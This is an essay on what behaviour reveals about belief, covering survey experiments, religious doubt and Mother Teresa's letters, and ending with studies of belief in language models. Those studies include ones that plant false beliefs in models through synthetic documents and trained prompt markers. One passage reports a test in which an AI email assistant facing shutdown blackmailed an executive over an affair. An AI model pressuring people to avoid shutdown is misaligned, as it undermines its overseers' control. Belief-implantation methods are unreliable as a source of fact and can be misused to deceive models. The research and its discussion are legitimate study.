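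Prior and colleagues offered no "don't know" option, and their instructions in 2004 encouraged people to guess on every question. They acknowledge two possible explanations for their result. Some respondents may have known a fact that was awkward for their party and admitted it only for money or when asked to be accurate. Others may not have known the answer, and guessed in their party's favour until they had a reason to think harder. *measurement gap*, a later paper on survey methods, calls the first behaviour partisan cheerleading and the second partisan guessing. People in 2008 spent a median of 30 seconds on the screen that explained the payments, compared with 9 seconds on the ordinary introduction, so they did at least notice the offer.

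The distinction matters for religion too. A churchgoer who says "God answers prayer" may know that he doesn't believe it, or may never have considered whether he does. If he hesitates more when money is at stake, that would be compatible with either.

### Whose answer counts as correct

Paying people for accuracy pays them to agree with whoever marks the answers. Suppose a woman thinks the government is hiding the true unemployment rate, which she puts at 10%, and she has heard that the official figure is 5%. Without payment, she says 10%. If a researcher offers her $2 for a correct answer, she says 5%, because she can guess which figure the researcher will accept. Her answer now matches that of her political opponents, although neither side has revealed a new belief.

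The appeal that Prior and colleagues used might have encouraged this, because respondents could reasonably take it as a request for the government's figure. It told them that the government gathers a lot of statistics about the economy, and that the researchers wanted to learn whether this information was getting through to the public. This is a bigger problem for questions on which many people have their own opinion, such as whether an election was fair, than for questions about figures few people estimate for themselves, such as the federal debt.

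Political scientists still disagree about how much of the partisan gap is sincere. *measurement gap* lists several studies that attribute much of it to the way people respond to surveys, but also cites contrary work by Berinsky, Peterson and Iyengar, and Malka and Adelman. Paying people for correct answers can exaggerate agreement if they give the answer they think the examiner will accept instead of their own. It can also exaggerate sincere disagreement if the payment is too small to outweigh the pleasure of supporting their party.

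The doomsday experiment avoided this difficulty because nobody had to mark anything. Camping's followers and the economists agreed that a cheque dated after 21 May would be worthless if his prophecy came true and worth $500 if it didn't. The experiment also avoided the surgeon's problem, because the followers' doctrine determined what money would be worth to them.

A similar test would be hard to arrange for most religious questions. If a researcher offered $2 for the correct answer to "Does God exist?", people would wonder which answer the researcher considered correct. Paying Catholics for correct answers about the Eucharist would show how well they knew the catechism, which a lapsed Catholic may know better than a devout one.

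### Doctrines that no event could check

Augenblick and colleagues suggest using their method to study other religious claims that events could prove false, such as claims about the effect of prayer on sickness. A researcher might offer churchgoers either $5 for certain or $20 if the patients their congregation prays for leave hospital sooner than similar patients. Accepting the gamble would be good evidence that someone expected the prayers to work, but refusing it would be much weaker evidence of doubt, since many believers think God won't answer prayers made for a study, or that it is wrong to bet on sick people.

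A bet about heaven can't be settled in this life, and no insurer sells a substitute for heaven. The best remaining test is to see what people do when religious authorities change what they say about the rewards. In 1966, for example, the Catholic bishops of the United States ended the obligation to avoid meat on Fridays outside Lent. Anyone who had avoided meat only for fear of sinning no longer had a reason to, but people who valued the custom as part of being Catholic could keep it.

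But the announcement changed more than the expected punishment. A good Catholic could now eat meat on a Friday, so people who cared about being good Catholics had less reason to abstain, and their neighbours would no longer think badly of them for eating it. In the rule's terms, B, v and s all fell. A Catholic who ate meat the next Friday might have been like Ana, Ben or Dee. Someone who kept abstaining for years would be more informative, because they evidently weren't doing it only to avoid punishment, but they could still have believed the whole creed.

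The table compares this approach with the other tests.

| Test | What it changes | What it can show | Where it fails | Can it test belief in an afterlife? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Offer money before or after a predicted event | What later money is worth if the doctrine is true | That someone strongly expects the event | Refusing money may be an act of faith, and few doctrines have a date | No |
| Insure people against a misfortune | How much they need God's protection | That some people in a group think God may protect them | Insurance may also calm people, and the result doesn't identify individuals | No |
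| Pay for correct answers | The reward for accuracy | That some people's usual answers overstate their beliefs | People may give the answer they think the examiner wants | No, because nobody can mark the answers |
| Remind people of their loyalties | The value of being a loyal member | That loyalty affects what people say | What people say may change when their beliefs don't | Only whether loyalty affects what people say about it |
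| Propose a check and listen for advance excuses | The risk of being proved wrong | That someone expects the check to fail | Some doctrines already predict that a check would find nothing | No |
| Watch everyday decisions that nobody would think devout | The setting, and the credit for being devout | That a doctrine guides ordinary conduct | Many doctrines have no bearing on everyday decisions | Sometimes, for example in decisions about risking death |
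| See what people do when authorities reduce a promised reward | The expected reward | Whether people were acting for the reward | The same announcement may change what a good believer does | Yes, but weakly |

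## Is there always a fact about whether someone believes?

Anyone who uses these tests assumes that there is a fact about whether the person believes. Suppose Gwen prays alone every night and says sincerely that the dead go to heaven. When a doctor finds a shadow on her lung, she is terrified. As an unbeliever might, she fears ceasing to exist, more than she fears pain, hell or leaving her children. Her prayers suggest that she believes in heaven, but her terror suggests that she doesn't. One of them may be misleading, or she may have no definite belief to discover.

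### Between believing and not believing

In *Acting Contrary to Our Professed Beliefs*, Schwitzgebel describes Kaipeng, a man rather like Gwen, who has studied the Stoics and sincerely judges that death is not bad. He can recite the arguments and finds them compelling, but he trembles on the battlefield, and not only because he expects pain. He may know this about himself and try to change it by meditating, without much success.

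Schwitzgebel identifies belief with a bundle of dispositions, so on his view a person can have some of them and lack the rest. He says such a person is "in-between" believing and not believing. He compares this to a computer that is reliable except after a print job. We can simply tell a child who wants to play games on it that it is stable, but we should tell a friend who has to print a dissertation that it isn't. Once we have fully described when it crashes, there is nothing more to discover about whether it is *really* stable. Likewise, we can say that Gwen prays, speaks and plans her funeral as a believer would, but faces her own death as an unbeliever would.

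A missing disposition doesn't always count against belief. Someone who believes that the ice on a pond is thin will normally warn other skaters, but he might keep quiet because he would enjoy watching them fall in. Similarly, if Gwen were afraid only of surgery rather than death, she could still believe in heaven.

If Gwen is serene at funerals and terrified in hospitals, saying that she believes in heaven to degree 0.6 doesn't explain the difference. Uncertainty alone also couldn't explain why Fay acts on her doctrine on Sunday but not on Tuesday. The philosopher Darrell Rowbottom suggests that a person's degree of belief can change with the setting. Schwitzgebel objects that this doesn't tell us what the person believes while mowing the lawn and thinking about something else. It also doesn't account for Gwen trembling while she sincerely affirms that there is a heaven.

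*In-Between Believing* (Schwitzgebel 2001) suggested that theories like Fodor's, on which beliefs are stored representations, can't account for such cases. In the later essay, Schwitzgebel accepts that they can, because a stored sentence might guide some of a person's reasoning and conduct but not the rest. This concession makes the claim that belief can be indefinite more plausible, since the claim no longer depends on accepting his own theory. But it also weakens the case for that theory, because its ability to explain in-between cases is Schwitzgebel's main argument for it, according to Moore's *Why beliefs are not dispositional stereotypes* (2023).

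### Fear on a glass walkway

The philosopher Tamar Gendler would say that Gwen does believe in heaven. *Alief and Belief* (Gendler, 2007) begins with the Grand Canyon Skywalk, a walkway that extends 70 feet beyond the canyon's rim and has a glass floor through which visitors can see thousands of feet down. One woman clutched the side with one hand and a guard's arm with the other. She must have believed that the walkway would hold, or she wouldn't have stepped onto it. Gendler attributes her fear to an "alief", an automatic response that combines a way of representing the surroundings, a feeling and a readiness to act. The sight of the drop sets off something like "High up! Not safe! Get off!", whatever the visitor believes.

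Alief differs from doubt. In an experiment by the psychologist Paul Rozin, people watched sugar go into two bottles and chose which to label "sugar" and which "sodium cyanide". They were then reluctant to eat sugar from the bottle labeled cyanide. If they had suspected that the sugar was poisoned, they would have felt lucky to survive eating it.

On this account, Gwen believes in heaven, but the thought of death sets off an alief, perhaps "The end! Get away!" This describes well the panic she feels when an aeroplane suddenly drops. It is less convincing if she spends months calmly working out what to do before she ceases to exist. Gendler says that people's beliefs show in how they bet, what they conclude on reflection and how they behave overall, so a fear that shapes Gwen's considered plans is more than an alief.

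Schwitzgebel also doubts that we can separate belief from alief as neatly as Gendler does. Gendler argues that beliefs change in response to evidence and aliefs change through habit. But a driver who starts using a new car park soon walks towards it without thinking, while people often defend their considered political opinions whatever the evidence. The objection is even stronger for religion. Gwen may have learned about heaven at five and never questioned it, while her fear may reflect what she has seen of death. If beliefs are the states that respond to evidence, her fear may fit that description better than her creed does. Albahari (2014) accepts that aliefs exist but denies that they explain as much as Gendler thinks.

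Alief can also produce a ritual. Gendler once borrowed cash because she had left her wallet at home, then searched her bag for the wallet to put the cash in. A man who lost his faith decades ago might likewise cross himself when a hearse passes. A whispered prayer in an emergency could also come from alief, though Schwitzgebel suspects that atheists who pray in foxholes usually at least entertain the idea that God exists.

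### Acting on a doctrine without believing it

Other philosophers separate religious commitment from belief. In *An Essay on Belief and Acceptance* (1992), L. Jonathan Cohen describes belief as a disposition to feel that something is true, and acceptance as a policy of using a claim as a premise when deciding what to think or do. In his view, people can choose what to accept but not what to believe. A lawyer may accept in court that her client is innocent while believing that he is guilty.

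William Alston applied a similar distinction to faith in the 1990s. He imagined a general who has to plan a battle without knowing where the enemy is. The general adopts the most likely account and commits his troops to it, though he doesn't feel sure it is true. Alston thought many sincere Christians accept their doctrines in this way. The general's attitude is about where the enemy is, not about whether it is good to have beliefs about that, so it isn't belief in belief. If Gwen accepts that there is a heaven, her terror doesn't count against her acceptance at all, because accepting a premise is a choice she can make even though she can't choose what she fears.

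Lara Buchak gives a more exact definition in *Can It Be Rational to Have Faith?* (2012). On her definition, an act expresses faith in a claim if the person is taking a risk on the claim and prefers to take it before looking at further evidence. The act is a risk if they would be glad to have done it should the claim be true, and would rather have done something else should it be false. A man who has faith in his fiancée's fidelity will marry her without first hiring a detective, even if the detective would charge nothing.

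Ben's fast fails the first condition. He gains 10 from being a believer and loses 10 from fasting, so the fast leaves him no worse off if there is no God. Cy does take a risk, but he would probably welcome more evidence. Someone who only wants the best average result can't expect to do worse by looking at free evidence before deciding. Buchak argues that a person can still rationally decline to look if they are already fairly confident, dislike risk, and might receive evidence that misleads them without settling the question. Faith in her sense therefore doesn't require feeling certain, though rational faith requires a fairly high degree of belief.

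Suppose an observer thinks a woman is equally likely to believe a doctrine, to accept it without believing it, or to do neither. In this invented example, 90% of believers pray in private, as do 85% of those who only accept the doctrine and 10% of everyone else. If the observer learns that she prays in private, the probability that she believes or accepts the doctrine should rise from 0.67 to 0.95, but the probability that she believes it should rise only from 0.33 to 0.49. If many religious people, like Alston's general, accept something without believing it, private ritual is good evidence of faith but weak evidence of belief.

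### Mother Teresa's letters

Mother Teresa, the Catholic nun who founded the Missionaries of Charity in Calcutta, asked her confessors to destroy her letters. The Church kept them, and in 2007 Brian Kolodiejchuk, the priest who led the case for her sainthood, published many of them as *Come Be My Light*. According to Time, they show that she felt no presence of God for nearly half a century, apart from one five-week break.

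In 1946 Mother Teresa reported hearing Christ tell her to work in the slums. The darkness came soon after she began the work in 1948. "I have no Faith," she wrote in an undated letter. Only that letter and one from 1959 express doubt that God exists. More often she complained that God didn't want her, or that she could say the community's prayers but no longer really prayed. Kolodiejchuk says in ZENIT's *The Light of Mother Teresa's Darkness* (2007) that even the sisters closest to her had no idea of the darkness.

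The atheist writer Christopher Hitchens told Time that Mother Teresa had realised religion was a human invention and tried to cure herself by professing her faith more and more. He compared her to Western communists who couldn't admit that the Soviet Union had failed, because doing so would have made their lives meaningless. Dennett and LaScola also refer to her "loss of faith". Kolodiejchuk replies that she had the feeling of not believing, but did not lack faith.

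Her complaints support Kolodiejchuk more than Hitchens, because it is hard to feel unwanted by someone you don't think exists. When Pope Pius XII died in October 1958, she prayed to him for proof that God was pleased with her order, and the darkness lifted at once for those five weeks. Asking for proof of God's approval, rather than of his existence, would be odd if she had privately concluded ten years earlier that he didn't exist.

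But the letters are imperfect evidence. She was writing to priests, in language they would expect, and addressed the undated letter to Jesus because a confessor suggested it. She may also have written to priests mostly when she was troubled. According to The Vindicator's *Research for sainthood reveals deep worries*, bleak statements recur in her private writings but don't predominate.

Her lack of feeling doesn't by itself show that she was in between believing and not believing. "Jack", the Southern Baptist minister in Dennett and LaScola's study, never heard God speak, even when he was a believer. He wondered why God never gave him the experiences other people described, and suspected they were making them up. Her two letters of doubt are better evidence that her belief was indefinite, but even these may be compatible with ordinary belief. Beddor argues in *Unsettled Belief* that we commonly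 say people believe things they don't treat as settled. Alief doesn't describe her state well, because she wrote of unanswered questions and not just a reflex of fear or emptiness.

When she says "I accept not in my feelings–but with my will", she goes on to say that she accepts the will of God. She was agreeing to suffer for him, which presupposes that he exists. The line seems to fit Cohen's account, but she was not adopting God's existence as a premise.

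Buchak's account fits better. In 1942 Mother Teresa secretly vowed to refuse God nothing, and she later wrote that remembering this vow had saved her when she was close to breaking. She also wrote that she was afraid to uncover her unanswered questions because of the blasphemy in them. Someone with faith in Buchak's sense might leave such questions alone, but so might someone deceiving herself. Her decades of devotion are very strong evidence of commitment, and without the letters we would have little reason to suspect that her belief was ever in question.

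### Ministers who stopped believing

Only two of the five ministers in Dennett and LaScola's study count themselves as nonbelievers. Jack and "Adam", the Church of Christ minister, are the clearest cases. Adam no longer reads scripture in the morning or asks God to guide his day, though he still leads worship on Sundays. Jack has stopped saying grace before meals. When his son asked whether he really believed, he answered "I don't believe any of it" before he had time to think.

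These two men's private conduct, spontaneous remarks and considered conclusions all agree, so we don't need alief or in-between belief to describe them now. They also gave up private devotions while continuing the public ones, as we would expect if private ritual is the better evidence of belief. But we can't tell from two men how often this happens. Three of the five participants came to the study through Dan Barker, a former minister who helps to run the Freedom from Religion Foundation, so the study was likely to find people who had already made up their minds.

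Jack's belief wasn't always so definite. About ten years before the interviews, he started reading the Bible closely to strengthen his faith. When it didn't make sense, he told himself that he must have misunderstood. He began saying aloud to himself that he no longer believed in God only in the autumn before he spoke to LaScola. There may not have been a particular day when he stopped believing. Schwitzgebel's account fits the years between his clear belief and his clear disbelief.

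"Darryl", a Presbyterian, is closer to Alston's general. When he was young, a terrorist attack killed a playmate, and he began to have frightening thoughts of suicide. He decided to live as if there was a God, whether or not there was one, because the alternative was despair. He now says that he believes in God, but that his view is closer to pantheism than to his church's teaching. He has not come to believe the doctrine his congregation would expect, whatever he accepted as a boy.

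"Rick", a campus minister, says he is an atheist if that means someone who doesn't believe in a supernatural God, but he doesn't consider himself one. He introduces the creed by inviting people to remember their forebears in the faith who said it. His attitude to a supernatural God seems definite, but it is unclear whether the things he does believe in deserve the name "God". Observing more of his conduct wouldn't settle that, though asking him what he means by the word might help.

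### Beliefs that have not sunk in

Conduct that doesn't fit a doctrine isn't enough to show that someone never believed it, because people often fail to act on things they undoubtedly believe. Many parents of young children, for example, haven't made a will, even though they know they won't live forever.

*Belief in Belief vs. Internalization*, a blog post that builds on Yudkowsky's, changes the story of the dragon in the garage. In this version, the owner correctly says that his invisible dragon leaves footprints in flour and eats the neighbourhood's dogs. The dragon eats the owner when he opens the garage door to show it to a visitor. He did believe in the dragon, since he had predicted the footprints correctly, but he hadn't absorbed the fact that a creature that eats large dogs might eat him.

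The man in Sagan's story makes the opposite combination of mistakes. He talks like a believer but predicts, like an unbeliever, that the flour will show nothing. To tell the two men apart, an observer should ask what each expects to happen as well as watch what he does.

As with Fay's padded invoice, it also helps to see how people react when someone points out the mismatch. Schwitzgebel describes a driver who reads that the bridge on his way to work is closed, and sets off towards it the next morning anyway. When he sees the bridge, he remembers and smacks his forehead. The day after, he does it again. He treats each trip as a blunder, which he wouldn't do if he had disbelieved the notice. (Schwitzgebel himself classes the driver as in between, because the news has changed so little of what he does.)

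A churchgoer may say that his unbelieving neighbours are going to hell but never warn them. He may not believe it, he may believe it but never have connected it with the family next door, or he may just be shy. If 80% of people who believe in such a hell never warn their neighbours, compared with 95% of people who don't, an observer who starts with a 50% probability that he believes should lower it only to 46%. If a friend asks why he has never said anything, and he is horrified and goes next door that evening, he probably believed it all along. If he looks embarrassed and changes the subject, the observer learns much less, because the churchgoer might be ashamed of his silence or of the doctrine.

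## Can an AI system's beliefs be inferred from its behaviour?

Language models are AI systems trained to continue text and usually trained further to act as assistants. They are unusually convenient for studying what behaviour reveals about belief, if it makes sense to say that they have beliefs at all, because researchers can do two things with them that they can't do with a person. They can ask a model the same question many times without it remembering the earlier times, by starting a fresh conversation for each one. They can also deliberately give it a new belief, by training it on thousands of documents that all assert the same falsehood, and then observe how that belief affects its behaviour.

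### What it would take for a machine to believe

Under Dennett's generous standard, any system whose behaviour we can predict well by treating it as a rational agent is "in the fullest sense of the word a believer" (quoted in *AI Wellbeing*, 2025). Simon Goldstein and Harvey Lederman (2025) apply this kind of view, which philosophers call interpretationism, to language models. On their definition, a system has certain beliefs and desires if and only if we can predict its actions well enough by supposing that it is rational and has them.

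The interpretationist definition of belief doesn't mention consciousness or anything else inside the system. *AI Wellbeing* discusses a simulated character, run by a language model, whose initial description gave it the goal of planning a Valentine's Day party. Suppose an observer assumes that the character wants the party to go well and that it believes people will come only if invited. If the observer can then predict whom the character will approach and what it will tell them, an interpretationist has good reason to call the character a believer.

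Other philosophers look for more than behaviour. In *Does ChatGPT Have a Mind?*, Goldstein and Levinstein consider internal representations as well as dispositions to act. They argue that language models meet key conditions from several theories of representation, but they find the evidence about action inconclusive. In *Why ChatGPT Doesn't Think*, Vincent Zhang and Daniel Stoljar argue that ChatGPT can't think because thinking requires responding rationally to evidence. Chalmers, in *What We Talk to When We Talk to Language Models*, attributes "quasi-beliefs" to language models. A quasi-belief is roughly what an interpretationist would call a belief, without the claim that it is a real one.

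All of them have a reason to care whether a model's answers are coherent. If the answers aren't, interpretationists have no basis for attributing beliefs to the model, and Zhang and Stoljar have a stronger case.

### One number behind sixteen answers

In *Beliefs and Behavior in Language Models*, Smolin and Wilder (2026) based an experiment on the interpretationist definition. If a model has a degree of belief that a patient has kidney disease, that one number should explain the probability it reports, whether it recommends screening, and which bets it recommends. An observer who infers the number from some of these answers should be able to predict the others.

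The study used 500 cases from each of three domains. The first was profiles of real American patients, and the question was whether each patient had chronic kidney disease. The second was games of Werewolf, in which players try to work out which of them are secretly werewolves. The third was descriptions of social-science experiments, and the question was whether the first of two conditions had produced a higher average than the second.

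Smolin and Wilder put 16 requests about each case to nine models. Three requests asked how likely the claim was: as a number, in words from "very unlikely" to "very likely", and as a choice between ranges. The other 13 asked for a yes-or-no decision. One of these was plain, such as whether to screen the patient. The remaining 12 formed four sets of three, and a consistent decision-maker should answer all three requests in a set alike. One set went roughly like this:

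- Screen the patient if the probability of disease is at least 20%.
- Accept or decline a bet that wins 4 points if the patient has the disease and loses 1 point otherwise.
- Decide whether to screen, given that missing a sick patient is four times as costly as screening a healthy one.

If p is the probability of disease, the bet wins 4p and loses 1 − p on average, so it is worth taking when p is above 0.2. Screening is also worthwhile when p is above 0.2 under the other two instructions.

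This is close to what Ramsey recommended, since no single choice has to reveal the belief. The researchers also needed a rule connecting the belief to the choices. Theirs is equivalent to:

odds of answering yes = (odds of z ÷ odds of t)^β

Here z is the model's inferred degree of belief, t is the degree of belief at which it is equally likely to answer yes or no, and β measures how sharply its answers switch from no to yes as z rises past t. The odds of a probability p are p ÷ (1 − p). Suppose t is 0.2 and β is 2. If z is 0.5, its odds are four times the odds of t, so the odds of a yes are 4², or 16 to 1, which is a 94% chance. If z is 0.1, the chance of a yes is only 16%. If β were 10, the model would almost always answer yes when z is 0.5 and no when z is 0.1.

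A single number could encode any pattern of answers if the rule could take any shape. Smolin and Wilder therefore required β to be positive, so that a higher degree of belief can only make a yes more likely. They also tied z to the probabilities the model reports, so a model with a z of 0.3 should report 0.3 on average. When they allowed two numbers per case instead of one, or a more flexible curve, their predictions hardly changed.

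The researchers fitted the rule on some cases and tested it on others. They scored its predictions with a concordance index, which measures how often the prediction correctly orders two cases that a model answered differently. Guessing would score 0.5 and perfect prediction 1. Predictions for the most capable models scored about 0.8 to 0.95, and those for weaker models scored much lower. They did this in both directions, predicting decisions from reported likelihoods and reported likelihoods from decisions.

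A harder test was to predict a kind of request they had left out when fitting the rule. For example, they could fit it on thresholds and costs and then predict bets, or fit it on two domains and predict the third. Predictions remained very accurate for the strongest models but got considerably worse for weaker ones.

### Would a spreadsheet pass?

A spreadsheet that calculated a risk score from a patient's age and weight, then compared it with whatever threshold a doctor typed in, would do very well on the kidney questions, but few people would say it had beliefs. An interpretationist can fairly reply that the spreadsheet would be useless at Werewolf, whereas the strongest models stayed predictable in all three domains and across different wordings. This range and consistency make the models a much better case for attributing beliefs than Dennett's lectern.

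This result doesn't show that a model stores an opinion about each patient. Every request included the patient's full profile and an instruction to reason before answering, so a model could have worked out its estimate afresh all sixteen times and reached nearly the same answer. Whether it did that or drew on a stored opinion matters to someone who agrees with Fodor, but not to an interpretationist.

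Smolin and Wilder also checked whether a model's decisions used information missing from the inferred belief. The man who claimed to have a dragon in his garage used such information when he made excuses that fitted an empty garage rather than his professed belief. A model's decisions would do the same if it seemed to give a group of patients the same probability of illness but recommended screening mostly for those who were ill. For capable models this extra information was small, below 5% on the researchers' relative measure.

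### When reports and actions come apart

Other researchers have found language models less coherent. Smolin and Wilder cite Zhu and Griffiths (2024), who found that models' probability judgements break the rules of probability, and Pal and colleagues (2025), who argue that models' stated confidence doesn't match their actions. A model might report a 60% chance of an event and then refuse a bet on it at two to one. The bet would gain 0.8 times the stake on average (0.6 × 2 − 0.4), so the model's report doesn't seem to reflect what it believes.

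A model can behave this way and still have a high concordance score, because the score depends only on the order of the cases. Suppose a model accepts the two-to-one bet only for patients to whom it gives at least a 70% chance of disease. An observer could predict its bets perfectly from its reports, even though it would refuse the bet for every patient between 33% and 70%, where its reported probabilities make the bet favourable.

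Smolin and Wilder therefore compared the point at which each model switched from no to yes with the point that the instructions implied. The strongest model they illustrate, GPT-5.6 Terra, came closest to the implied point, regardless of how the decision was phrased. Weaker models strayed further and, like people who dislike risk, often needed a higher probability to switch to yes when the decision was a bet. The researchers suggest that weaker models may still have degrees of belief, since their answers rise and fall together, but not on a scale of probabilities. If so, an observer could still learn a lot about a model's reports from its actions, and vice versa, even if Pal and colleagues are right that the two diverge.

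For the best models, a single reported probability gave over 90% of the predictive power of all the other answers together. With religious belief, by contrast, asking people directly is often the least reliable way to learn what they believe.

One reason may be that nothing in the experiment gave a model a motive to profess one answer over another. Two terms from the rule for ritual, the value of being seen (s) and the value placed on being a believer (v), were both about zero. Nobody thinks better of an assistant for believing that a particular patient has kidney disease. Most people would also report their beliefs accurately on questions like that, including Ben, who keeps his fasts but thinks the doctrine is almost certainly false. A harder test would use claims that developers have trained a model to affirm.

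The experiments also covered only single decisions about a claim that is either true or false. Smolin and Wilder point out that a sceptic could accept all their results and still deny that the models believe anything. They also warn that models may form and revise beliefs quite differently from people, even where the models' beliefs predict behaviour as well as people's do.

### Changing an answer by reasoning

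Many language models write out reasoning before they answer. Chance affects what they write, so two attempts at the same question can differ. Smolin and Wilder tested how much this matters with Gemma 3 12B and DeepSeek V3.2.

For each of 30 cases per domain, the model wrote five separate passages of reasoning, and five probability estimates were collected after each passage. Suppose one passage about a Werewolf player called Jamie focuses on her evasive answers, and the estimates that follow are all near 0.6. Another passage gives an innocent explanation, and the estimates that follow are near 0.3. If the reasoning made no difference, estimates after the same passage would vary as much as estimates after different passages. But the choice of passage typically explained about half of the variation within a case.

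The researchers then had models write a passage of reasoning before answering, and tried to predict a model's decisions from the likelihoods it reported, and its likelihoods from its decisions. Predictions were generally more accurate, sometimes by a wide margin, when both answers followed the same passage than when they followed different passages about the same case. But answers that followed a different passage still helped. The models' estimates evidently depended partly on what they had learned in training and partly on the reasoning they had just written.

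This isn't very surprising, because a passage of reasoning usually hints at its conclusion even when it contains no number. It does matter to an observer, who may not learn what a model concluded in one conversation by asking it in another. (Whether the belief then belongs to the model or only to that conversation is a separate question.)

### Teaching a model that cakes bake at 450°F

Smolin and Wilder had to infer beliefs that the models already had, whereas Slocum, Minder and colleagues (2025), in *Believe It or Not*, tried to implant each of 24 false claims in a language model, Llama 3.3 70B. Some claims were plausible, such as that a particular golfer had turned down a move to a rival tour. Others were absurd, such as that gravity weakens with the cube of distance, when it weakens with the square. One claim was that cakes normally bake at 450°F, which is 100 degrees too hot.

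They compared three methods. The first was prompting. They wrote 20 persuasive sets of instructions for each claim and used the most effective set. The second was editing, which changes the connections inside a model so that, for instance, it associates the best temperature for baking a cake with 450°F instead of 350°F. The third was training the model on 40,000 invented documents, such as news articles and textbook passages, that treated the claim as true, mixed with an equal number of ordinary web pages.

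Slocum and colleagues then measured belief depth, which is how far the model uses, defends and represents an implanted claim like its ordinary knowledge. They used three criteria:

- Generality: does the model use the claim when a task depends on it only indirectly? The researchers asked for the code for a smart oven, for safety procedures in a commercial bakery, and for an estimate of a bakery's maintenance budget, which depends on how hot its ovens run.
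- Robustness: does the model keep to the claim under pressure? They told it that someone had trained it on something false and that it should answer from first principles. They asked it to find the errors in a text that assumed the claim, and they had a second model argue against it over four turns.
- Internal representation: do the model's internal states treat the claim like a true statement? They tested this with probes, which are simple statistical classifiers that try to tell true statements from false ones using the numbers inside the model.

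*Interpretability Propositional and Mechanistic Needs Behavior* lists four similar standards for counting an internal state as a belief. The state should generally be true where we expect the system to be right, fit with the system's other beliefs, occur across many subjects and guide what the system does. An implanted falsehood fails the first standard by design, but the other three overlap with Slocum and colleagues' criteria.

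Editing did badly throughout. Prompting and training on documents both did well on generality, except with the absurd claims. A prompted model would write 450°F into the oven's code just as a document-trained model would, so an observer who saw only the code couldn't tell which model wrote it.

When challenged, the prompted models often abandoned the claim, while the document-trained models mostly kept it unless it was absurd, and sometimes tried to persuade their opponent. Longer reasoning made almost no difference. In one example, a document-trained model mentioned the common advice of 350°F but still chose 450°F.

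The model trained on false physics is a borderline case. It used the inverse-cube law to solve problems, but when the researchers asked it to criticise a text that stated the law, it correctly identified the law as false. Schwitzgebel might describe it as in between believing and not believing. Like Fay, who talks to God at her bedside and forgets him at the office, the model acts on the claim in some settings but not in others.

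Robustness under challenge can be a sign of belief, since most people who know that cakes bake at 350°F would also stand firm against a clever debater. This may seem odd given Van Leeuwen's view that factual beliefs yield to evidence, and a baker who ignored every argument against 450°F would seem stubborn or loyal to a theory. But the model's challengers offered only arguments, not evidence such as a burnt cake. A high score therefore shows how entrenched a claim is, but it doesn't show that the model would respond sensibly to real evidence.

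### What the probes found

The internal evidence was less clear. Standard probes trained on ordinary true and false statements classified most claims from both prompts and documents as true, and the correct version as false. By this measure, the prompted models seemed to believe the claims they gave up under pressure.

Slocum and colleagues then built stricter probes in a smaller model, trained to separate implanted falsehoods from true statements. These probes detected most of the implanted claims. They failed on the most plausible claims from invented documents, including all of those about events after the model's original training data ended. A probe's success doesn't show that the model disbelieved the claim, because the invented documents used words expressing surprise more often than ordinary web pages do, and the probes may have picked up traces of that.

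Looking inside a model can therefore add evidence, but it doesn't yet give the kind of answer Fodor would hope for, because a probe can find a difference between two sets of statements without showing whether the difference is about truth.

### Can a prompt be enough?

Training on documents takes a separate run for each set of claims. Sutradhar and Roger (2026), in *Can You Make Models Believe False Facts in the Prompt?*, tried to train one model to believe any claim placed between special markers in its prompt. They trained it on documents about many false claims, with the relevant claim placed before each document, and tested it on claims it had never seen.

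A response counted as belief only if the model acted on the claim and never mentioned the prompt as its source, even in its written reasoning. Before the extra training, the main model, the small Qwen3-8B, met this standard in 9% of responses to simple questions. When it went along with a claim, it almost always attributed the claim to the prompt. The share of responses that met the standard rose to 65% after training on 100 claims and 86% after 10,000.

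They also had a user object twice, first asking whether the model was sure and then insisting that authoritative references stated the opposite. The original model still asserted the false claim at the end in 0.6% of conversations, and the trained model in 47%. The likelihood ratio is about 78, so an observer who saw a model keep asserting the claim should be very confident that it was the trained one. To conclude that the model also believed the claim, the observer would need to know how often a model keeps asserting a claim only because it has learned to follow whatever the markers contain.

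Results from a larger model, Qwen3.6-27B, are a reason to worry about this. After similar training, it went along with about 90% of the claims, but its rate of doing so without mentioning the prompt was at most 20%.

Sutradhar and Roger added a second stage of training that rewarded the smaller model for acting on a claim without naming its source. This raised the share of conversations in which it held out to 55%. They acknowledge that the reward may have taught the model to stop mentioning the prompt without deepening its belief. A child whose parents corrected her whenever she said "the priest says God is watching" would soon learn to leave out the priest, whatever she believed. The reward also covered the model's written reasoning, which might otherwise have been evidence of its beliefs, much as private conduct is for a person.

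So they also looked inside the model with a tool that translates its internal states into the words those states point towards. They counted how many of the top ten words were ones like "false" or "mistaken". When the original model had just read a false claim between the markers, the average was 0.53, compared with less than 0.01 for a true claim. After the first stage of training, the average was about 0.01 for both.

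This is what we would expect if the model had come to believe the claims, but training may instead have partly suppressed the model's tendency to register falsehoods in its instructions. When the researchers put well-known falsehoods in the prompt without the markers, the average also fell, from 1.74 in the original model to about 0.3 in the trained ones. Sutradhar and Roger say that behaviour can't distinguish a model that believes a claim from one that has learned to go along with it.

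The researchers ran into the same difficulty with claims about the model's own situation. In one test, an AI email assistant at a fictional company learns that an executive plans to shut it down and is having an affair. The trained 27B model used the affair to pressure him in 13 of 120 runs. When the markers contained a claim that the situation was real, it did so in 8 of 120, which isn't a clear change. Either the model didn't believe the claim or believing it didn't change what it did, and the researchers don't claim to know which.

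### Does a prompted model believe in belief?

Like Ben, an ordinary prompted model acts on a claim in everyday tasks, but the contrary view survives and can come out. When Slocum and colleagues explicitly told a model to pretend that a claim was true, it behaved much like an ordinary prompted model, doing well on direct questions and badly once they asked it to scrutinise its answers.

But Ben and the prompted model act for different reasons. Ben fasts because being a believer matters to him, and he would do it even if nobody had asked. The prompted model uses 450°F because its instructions contain that figure, and without them it goes back to 350°F. People who value a belief also tend to protect it, by making excuses in advance or flinching from the thought of giving it up. The prompted models mostly dropped the claim when someone pressed them.

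Qwen3-8B is more like Cohen's lawyer, who argues in court from a premise she doesn't believe. Its habit of attributing claims to its prompt is rather like her saying "my client maintains". Even this comparison is generous, because the lawyer chose her policy and has reasons for it, whereas we know only that the model's training made it likely to follow instructions.

None of these experiments tested whether a model thinks it is good to hold a belief. To test this, researchers would have to look for cases where a model protects a belief from refutation without having been told or trained to. For example, they might let it choose what to read and see whether it avoids documents that could refute the belief.

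## What are the limits of inferring an AI system's beliefs from its behaviour?

Suppose a company has an AI assistant tidy its shared files at night. The assistant says that people often want files back after deleting them, and it copies every file to a backup drive before removing it, even when no employee is online. If a human employee did this alone at night, we would probably conclude that he believed what he said, since the copying takes time and nobody will thank him for it. That conclusion is harder to draw about the assistant, because it may not have given anything up, it may have grounds to suspect that somebody is checking, and it learned both the warning and the precaution from text that people wrote.

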